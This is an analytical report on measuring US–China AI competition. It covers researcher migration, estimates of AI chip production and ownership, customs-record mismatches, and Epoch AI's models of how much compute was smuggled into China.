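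Some real decline is still likely. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, lists shorter visas for science and engineering researchers, more refusals and a new $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Government records would give a firmer count, and they show actual nationality, which MacroPolo has to infer from a first degree. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) charts the share of American science and engineering doctorates that go to Chinese nationals. But a doctorate shows only where someone trained, so an analyst needs another source to find out where they went next.

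### The people behind DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, searched the OpenAlex database for the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers and found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever listed Chinese institutions, and 49 (24 per cent) had at some point listed an American one.

A June 2026 update by the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 people. It found that 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations, or 53.5 per cent, have had purely Chinese careers. The other 85 have no known affiliation, so the true share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent. The people missing from the 2025 data had published very little and were probably junior. If the same is true of these 85, many of them may never have worked abroad, and the true share is more likely to be in the upper part of the range.

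Other sources describe DeepSeek's staff differently. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* calls the team "entirely educated in China", and The Economist says that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, since an affiliation can be a short visit that leads to no degree. Of the 49 people with American affiliations, 31 had affiliations lasting only one year. Counting only affiliations of two years or more cuts the share with American experience from 24 per cent to 9 per cent.

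Some of the ties may belong to other people. OpenAlex has to infer which papers are by the same author, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American institutions on Zegart and Johnston's list include Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel cell company, which are unlikely affiliations for language model engineers, though the author lists also include business staff and people who label data. OpenAlex's record for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, shows him moving repeatedly between China and the United States, and may well combine several people's careers. Such errors would make the team look more international than it is. OpenAlex would also miss foreign degrees that led to no publication, which would have the opposite effect.

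Zegart and Johnston's sample cannot support their further conclusion that the United States is failing to keep the researchers it trains. Researchers who trained in the United States and stayed there would have had little reason to co-author a DeepSeek paper, so those who went back to China are bound to dominate the sample. The Carnegie study is better evidence on retention because it started with people in the United States and then checked where they went. The sampling problem does not affect Zegart and Johnston's finding that a Chinese company built a strong model with a team whose members mostly had little or no American experience.

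### A few stars or a large workforce

MacroPolo studies top researchers because it considers them the most likely to make breakthroughs, but it acknowledges that others favour building a large workforce of less specialised engineers. Yang Zhilin's career supports MacroPolo's choice. He was one of the ten researchers in the Carnegie sample who went to China. He took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. An analyst who knew only that 87 per cent of the sample had stayed would have missed him. But a talented founder also needs many capable staff, and DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on its V3 model.

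Counts of the wider AI workforce differ so much that they almost certainly measure different things. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) cites Stanford HAI's count of top AI authors and inventors, which gives the United States 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,500. Times Higher Education reports that the data firm Digital Science puts China first with 30,000 active researchers, which The Economist says is more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Digital Science's figure for the United States must therefore be below 30,000, less than a seventh of Stanford HAI's.

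If India ranks second with 50,460 people, Stanford HAI must have either counted fewer in China or left China out. Either way, the ranking is not a believable measure of China, which publishes over twice as many AI papers as the United States. Poor coverage is the most likely explanation.

Profile data probably have the same weakness, because LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports that India has the most workers who list AI skills on their profiles and sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. MacroPolo found that nearly all top researchers with first degrees from India went abroad in 2019, and that a fifth worked in India by 2022.

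Conference samples also miss people who don't publish. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent have a Chinese first degree. The GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference also suggests that people who build frontier models in secret have a different mix of backgrounds from those who present papers. Chinese academics have an extra reason to present, since promotion often depends on top conference papers.

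NeurIPS could also become a less representative sample of Chinese researchers. The Wire China (2026) quotes a member of the 2026 NeurIPS organising committee who wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If Chinese scientists began submitting their work elsewhere, China's share at NeurIPS would fall even if no researchers had moved to another country.

### China's limits on travel

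Since early 2026, China has made it harder for some researchers to leave. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reported that the requirement is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it affects.

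A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The law firm Han Kun (2026) reads it as requiring an actual violation and says nobody may be kept in the country merely for their occupation or employer. The approvals that Bloomberg describes depend on a person's work, so they presumably have some other basis. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), thinks outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases. TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported case by 6 November.

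These limits will make stay rates harder to interpret. The Economist's figure of 68 per cent comes from a conference in December 2025, before the reported restrictions on private firms, so it mostly reflects where people chose to work or could find jobs. A higher figure in 2027 might only mean that more people needed permission to leave. The limits could also lead ambitious researchers to go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important, a prediction that InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg.

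### Sharing controlled knowledge with foreign nationals

The United States restricts some transfers of knowledge within its own borders. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, BIS treats this as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, and the company may need a licence. Lawyers call such a transfer a deemed export. The rule does not cover employees who are permanent residents of the United States, published information, or most basic research that scientists intend to publish.

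Talent figures can help officials estimate how much a stricter rule would harm American research. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, the share with a first degree from China rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to about 35 per cent now. Many of them may be permanent residents or American citizens, so a rule on Chinese nationals would probably apply to a smaller share, but a broad rule could still disrupt much American research. Ten of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample later went to China, and a rule that shut out all 100 to stop those ten would have shut out nearly nine who stayed for each one who went to China.

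The figures are much weaker evidence that a stricter rule would protect anything. Yang became known at Carnegie Mellon for widely cited papers, and the deemed export rule does not cover published work. The know-how that officials would most want to protect is unpublished and mostly held inside companies, which samples drawn from conference papers cover least. Location is also a poor guide to who has this know-how, since two engineers may leave the same laboratory for Beijing when only one of them has worked on a large training run.

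A licensing officer would need to know which unpublished methods the applicant would see and whether engineers in the applicant's home country already use them. If they do, refusing the licence protects little. DeepSeek's staff records suggest that China can find many capable engineers at home, but they don't show which methods those engineers know.

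## Chip sales and customs records

Training a frontier model takes both know-how and thousands of AI chips, and the chips are easier to track than unpublished know-how. Chip designers report their revenue but seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell or where the chips end up. Analysts therefore estimate the world total from company accounts, estimate each owner's share, and use customs records to infer which countries received the chips.

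Estimates of China's share of AI compute differ depending on whether chips are counted by owner or by country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 is in China.

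### From revenue to chips

The basic method is to divide a company's revenue from AI chips by the average price of a chip. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in the open market, reports revenue only for its whole data centre division, which also sells ordinary processors. Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI estimates the rest. In the first quarter of 2025 the division took in $3.67 billion, and they put the AI share at 35 to 45 per cent. AMD's main AI chip at the time, the MI300X, sold for $10,000 to $15,000. Its rated 8-bit speed is about 1.3 times that of Nvidia's H100. Taking the middle of each range, and treating every AI chip AMD sold as an MI300X:

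AI chip revenue: $3.67 billion × 0.40 = $1.47 billion

Chips: $1.47 billion ÷ $12,500 ≈ 117,000

Compute: 117,000 × 1.3 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The lowest revenue share combined with the highest price gives 111,000 H100e, and the highest share with the lowest price gives 215,000. Neither combination is likely, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with new random values for the uncertain numbers. If every value in the two ranges is equally likely, 90 per cent of the results fall between about 123,000 and 193,000 H100e.

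The real uncertainty is greater, because AMD does not disclose how much of its revenue comes from each chip. Such a breakdown matters most when a company is replacing one generation of chips with the next. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total compute of the chips shipped doubled to two million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An analyst who assumed that the mix of chips had not changed would have missed about a third of the growth in compute.

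Some companies design chips for their own use, so the chips have no market price. For Google, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Broadcom's managers have put the share from custom processors at 65 to 70 per cent, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates how much of that came from Google, then divides it by a price per chip, estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin, to get the number of chips.

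Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, but it costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for over $20,000. Estimating the number of Trainium2 chips by dividing Amazon's spending by the H100's price would therefore miss four in five. Josh You and colleagues instead start with two Amazon data centre sites that together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon's cloud revenue and analysts' comments suggest that this is roughly half of those in use, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of two to three million.

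Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures and the most in those for Nvidia, which has disclosed total sales for two recent generations of chips. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, so the estimate of the world total is more reliable than the figures for most other designers.

### What the factories can make

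Sales estimates also have to fit within what factories can produce. An AI chip needs processor dies, which TSMC cuts from silicon wafers, and stacks of fast memory. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much of each the leading designers use. A sales estimate is too high if it implies more packaging than TSMC could have supplied. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory as the bottlenecks in 2025, so a limit based on dies alone would have been too high.

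Estimates based on production limits can also be wrong. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley looked at how much packaging capacity TSMC had allocated to Amazon and predicted 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips for the year. Epoch AI's later estimate is about two million.

Capacity is a better guide to sales when buyers want every chip the factories can make. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that demand has been this high in 2026. Even then, factories may produce chips that nobody is allowed to buy. In April 2025, new American controls stopped AMD from exporting the MI308, which it had designed for China, and the company took an $800 million charge. A packaging estimate would include any MI308s AMD had already made, but a revenue estimate would not.

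Component figures are also useful for export licensing. American policy on Nvidia's H200 requires evidence that exports to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using its figures to check this.

### Huawei's output

Huawei makes China's leading domestic AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI has no revenue-based model for estimating their sales and relies on outside analysts. Most of these analysts put 2024 output of the main Ascend chip, the 910B, at 400,000 to 450,000 units, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000.

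The figures for 2025, when Huawei was moving to the newer 910C, vary much more. Josh You and colleagues compare estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the broker Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The last column below converts each estimate into H100e, using the ratios implied by Epoch AI's estimate (about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C).

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
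|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | about 230,000 (910C only) |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 for all models | | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and gives a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's figures are below that range. The range is probably too narrow, because it allows for some error in SemiAnalysis's numbers but hardly for the possibility that Bernstein is right.

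The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China could make without foreign parts. Huawei used processor dies from TSMC and imported memory until the United States tightened its controls. An official estimating what Huawei could produce without those supplies would need a figure like Commerce's, while the higher estimates are better for working out how much compute China gained in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

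### Rated speed and useful work

Even an exact count of Huawei's chips would leave their total compute uncertain. Published speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant. No 8-bit speed is available for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed.

Rated speed also overstates what a chip can do if its processor often has to wait for data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* therefore also compares memory bandwidth, the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its processor. When thousands of chips work on one model, slow links between them cause similar delays. By rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China, but Epoch AI warns that this may not be true of real-world performance.

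Rated speed understates how useful other chips are. Nvidia designed the H20 for China when American rules limited processing speed, so it has only about 15 per cent of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, but its memory bandwidth is slightly higher. When a language model writes a long answer, memory bandwidth often matters more than processing speed, so for this work an H20 can be worth several times the 0.15 H100e that trackers assign to it. China's total in H100e may therefore give too much weight to its Huawei chips and too little to its H20s. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips by how well they run models, taking into account memory and the links between chips.

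### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI divides the world total among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own data on large data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about five million H100e, a quarter of the total.

The database groups companies based in mainland China into a single category. Epoch AI infers which chips belong in it partly from their design, since the vast majority of H20s and other models made to comply with export controls went to Chinese buyers. China's share has fallen over time and is now smaller than that of any of the biggest American owners. That share excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

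Where a company is owned is a poor guide to where it operates. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. It links companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions, but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor its operations on a country's territory are enough to give that country's government control. For example, Switzerland can regulate a Swiss company's head office, but not the local permits for its factory abroad.

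### What customs codes can identify

Customs records are better evidence of location because they show goods entering or leaving a country. They also don't depend on what Chinese companies choose to disclose. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for verified Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, partly because so little information is public.

Traders have to declare each shipment under a code from the Harmonized System, an international list of goods. The first six digits mean the same everywhere, and countries can add more. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. Ordinary servers and many ordinary parts have the same codes. AI servers are harder to distinguish from other servers than from laptops,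 which have their own six-digit code. Tom's Hardware warns that codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, but this is true only of the broad computer heading, 8471.

Analysts disagree on which customs codes to use. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, neither of which is among the codes that Tom's Hardware attributes to Nvidia. World imports under 8542.31 came to $304 billion in 2023, but the code covers all kinds of processors and controllers, including those for cars and household appliances.

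Chip trade figures are also hard to interpret because a chip may cross several borders before anyone uses it. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that South Korea, a major chipmaker, buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there. Once a manufacturer installs a chip in a server, customs officers record the server, so the semiconductor figures no longer include the chip.

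More detailed customs codes help a little. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to identify the ten-digit American codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for all other imports. This is strong evidence of an investment boom, but the category is too broad to show how many chips were imported.

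Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by starting its customs estimate in Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A tracker who looked only at the first destination would still make mistakes, because a chip may go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data centre in Texas. Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of American trade in AI-related products.

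Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78 per cent. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to the export controls.

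### Why China has both 5 and 10 per cent

A third, still higher estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally, up to the end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, imports | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including its own | about 10% |
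| ChinaTalk | Chips that Chinese users can reach, including rented and smuggled ones | about 12.5% |

Smuggling could account for much of the difference between the two Epoch AI figures. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, so 5 per cent is about one million. Adding the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by then raises the share to just over 8 per cent. The world total stays the same because it already includes the smuggled chips, under other owners. The customs estimate captures smuggled chips only if some customs office recorded them, so how many it includes is uncertain.

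Counting chips by location instead of ownership probably does not explain the gap. When a Chinese company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, they count towards China's share in the owners database but towards Malaysia's in a count by location, so switching to location should lower China's share. Foreign-owned chips in China would raise it, but there are probably few of these.

The periods also differ, which matters in such a fast-growing market. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, it would have increased by nearly 60 per cent between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. But the American share of new compute also rose in those months, so the extra half-year is unlikely to have doubled China's share.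 Part of the remaining difference may come from smaller Chinese chip designers, since Huawei's are the only Chinese chips in the owners database.

Some chips are hard to assign to a country under any definition. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so together these chips have more compute than Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in all of 2025. Whether they count as China's depends on who has paid for them and whether the tracker includes Hong Kong, but nobody was using them.

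### The gap in Malaysia's records

Two countries normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. Comparing these records, which economists call mirror statistics, can reveal goods hidden from one of the customs services. Juniewicz applied this method to servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

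Smuggling would produce this pattern if exporters in Malaysia lied about their shipments and importers in China reported them truthfully. Someone diverting American chips has good reason to hide them from Malaysian officials, who cooperate with the US government. The buyer in China has less reason to hide them, because American export controls do not make the import illegal under Chinese law.

Malaysian customs officers have found shipments with this kind of false paperwork. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they seized 30 servers in October 2026 in the free trade zone at the country's main airport. The exporter had declared them as electric components, bound for another Asian country. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers, but did not name the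 destination.

These servers were worth about $407,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's records would buy about 7,900 servers, or about 63,000 chips if each server held eight.

Some of the gap may have innocent causes. According to the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade*, Malaysia's export figures exclude the cost of freight and insurance, while its import figures include it. If China values its imports the same way, its figure should be somewhat higher than Malaysia's. But shipping is a small part of the cost of a $407,000 server, so it cannot explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Goods that left Malaysia in December 2025 and arrived in January would narrow the gap, because they would lower China's total.

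Indirect trade could have a larger effect. Customs services usually record imports by the country that made the goods, and exports by the last destination the exporter knew of. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who sends them on to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, even if everyone reported honestly. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) notes that Malaysia is a major producer of AI servers, so this may be common. An analyst could test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and other trading centres are large enough to explain the gap between the two countries' records. The two countries may also record the same goods under different codes, for instance if the exporter declares computer parts and the importer declares a server.

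The servers may also have been legal to sell. Many servers contain no AI chips, and for part of the period Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China. Malaysia did not require a permit to export or re-export advanced American chips until July 2025. For the first 18 months, exporters therefore had less reason to deceive Malaysian officials, though American law could still apply. The gap is good evidence that something unusual was happening, and smuggling likely caused at least part of it, but the $3 billion figure is much less certain.

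A rise in Malaysia's imports is weaker evidence than the mirror gap. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. The figures come from Taiwanese government data by way of a social media post. They appeared within two weeks of the end of April, so such data can serve as an early warning. But buyers may have been hurrying to beat American restrictions due in May, or sending chips to Malaysian server factories. Even if the whole mirror gap were smuggling, it would equal less than 30 per cent of the $11.3 billion of GPUs that Malaysia imported from January 2024 to April 2025.

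Mirror statistics also miss smuggling if both sides misdescribe the goods or if no customs officer records them. Records of individual shipments can help because they may identify the goods and the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It believes its results almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Such a search would have missed the servers at the Malaysian airport, which were declared as "electric components".

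## Estimates of smuggled and rented computing power

Trade records miss some smuggling, so analysts start with the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered and estimate how much remains hidden. Few people still doubt that smuggling happens, and the argument is now about how much. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was going on, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

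Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public estimate of the compute smuggled into China. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers only chips that physically entered China in breach of American controls. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, mostly legally, and ChinaTalk puts that compute at about a million H100e.

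A smuggled chip is diverted from the legal supply chain outside China and then resold to a buyer inside China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI modeled diversion and resale separately. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two models should produce roughly the same estimate.

### Working up from known diversions

Epoch AI compiled a dozen diversion cases from indictments and news reports. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or almost 300,000 H100e. The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were Nvidia B200s, which have about 2.5 times the H100's rated speed.

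Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute. Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro account for 141,000 H100 equivalents. Another 111,000 come from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, and anything from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also takes about a fifth off the total because some allegations will be false or exaggerated. With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

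Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000

Other cases: about 30,000

Known arrivals: 192,000 × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100e

The last step is to divide the known arrivals by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has been detected.

| Detection rate | Calculation | Total smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,500,000 H100e |
| 25% | 150,000 ÷ 0.25 | 600,000 H100e |
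| 80% | 150,000 ÷ 0.80 | 187,500 H100e |

Epoch AI's central detection rate is 25 per cent. Its full Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI made a guess, drawing on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. The report gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. In the simplified version, a ceiling of 60 per cent would raise the lowest total from 187,500 to 250,000 and leave the highest unchanged. An error at the bottom of the range would matter far more, because a floor of 20 per cent instead of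 10 would halve the highest total.

Tax evasion may also be a poor guide because the detection rate needed here is the share of compute detected, not the share of cases. Large schemes place conspicuous orders. If that makes them easier to catch, investigators could know about most of the smuggled compute even if they have missed most of the smugglers. But this might not hold if they have missed even one scheme as large as the alleged Super Micro one, and they may have. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a press report in which two unnamed people describe shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies, more than all the chips in Epoch AI's dozen cases. The claim is unproven, and some of the chips may already be on Epoch AI's list under Megaspeed.

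More cases have surfaced since April. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 chips at eight per server. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) describes continuing criminal investigations in which prosecutors treat Nvidia as a witness. Any new cases involving chips that arrived before 2026 would raise both the number of known arrivals and the detection rate, so the estimated total would not necessarily rise.

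Officials can also know about a scheme long before the public does. BIS put a hold on some of the Super Micro shipments well before prosecutors announced charges, so its detection rate must be higher than the rate outsiders have to assume.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that at least half of the servers went there.

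One of the three, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the co-founder denies the charges, the third man has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

The indictment does not name the buyer. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and lists the Chinese technology group Alibaba among the final customers. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and Quartz (2026) notes that American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

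Comparing the orders with Thailand's data centre capacity would have raised doubts about them. Grunewald notes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The power figure is reasonable, since Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, and 100 megawatts comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. OBON, a little-known company that had announced plans in 2024 for a small data centre in Bangkok, would have needed perhaps a third of the country's capacity.

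The check needs only the size of the orders and a rough figure for the country. It is also harder to evade than a check of the customer's paperwork. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough space. Fake leases might satisfy an auditor who asks where the servers are, but they do not increase Thailand's electricity supply.

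Still, the check shows only that the servers were probably not all running in Thailand. They could have been in storage or in a third country, so prosecutors need other evidence that the servers went to China. The method also works only for very large orders. A buyer of 1,000 chips would need little more than a megawatt of power, which hardly anyone would find suspicious.

The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a new indictment from December 2026, which alleges that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer as separate companies and added their chips together. They may well be separate, but Epoch AI's two largest cases could include some of the same chips. If all the Megaspeed chips were duplicates,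 known arrivals in the simplified version would fall from about 150,000 H100e to 110,000, and the total at a 25 per cent detection rate from 600,000 to about 440,000. The effect would be the same if the missing chips never went to China, and Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of them.

### Counting sellers in China

Chinese law does not forbid selling export-controlled chips within China, so dealers can advertise, and reporters can find and interview them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

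For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each with a yearly volume of between 204 and 12,000 chips. These ranges are so wide that the middle is best taken on a logarithmic scale, where it is as many times larger than the bottom as the top is larger than it. That gives about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that the final users import the rest themselves:

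Through dealers: 75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

All smuggled chips: 117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

This version is probably too low, because it assumes that every seller handles a typical volume, while a few very large sellers can account for much of the trade. The Financial Times found one company that had sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025. Epoch AI allows for more such sellers in that period, when American restrictions on the H20 gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy from smugglers.

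Dealers can also make the count too high. They may sell to one another, so that the model counts some chips more than once, and they may advertise chips they do not have. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

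The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for all of 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Averaging the two models

Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion because indictments often specify quantities.

| Model | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
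| Resale | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion gets more weight, because both models produce some very high totals that pull the average up. The lower end of the combined interval is above the lower end of both models' intervals. Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other.

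That narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated, and they are partly related. Five of the dozen diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. Epoch AI acknowledges that the Financial Times's report of over $1 billion in smuggled chips in mid-2025 may describe some of the same servers as the Super Micro indictment. If reporters exaggerated these cases, both models' estimates would be too high, and averaging them would not correct the error. A more cautious interval would run from about 180,000 to 2.3 million H100e, the outer limits of the two models.

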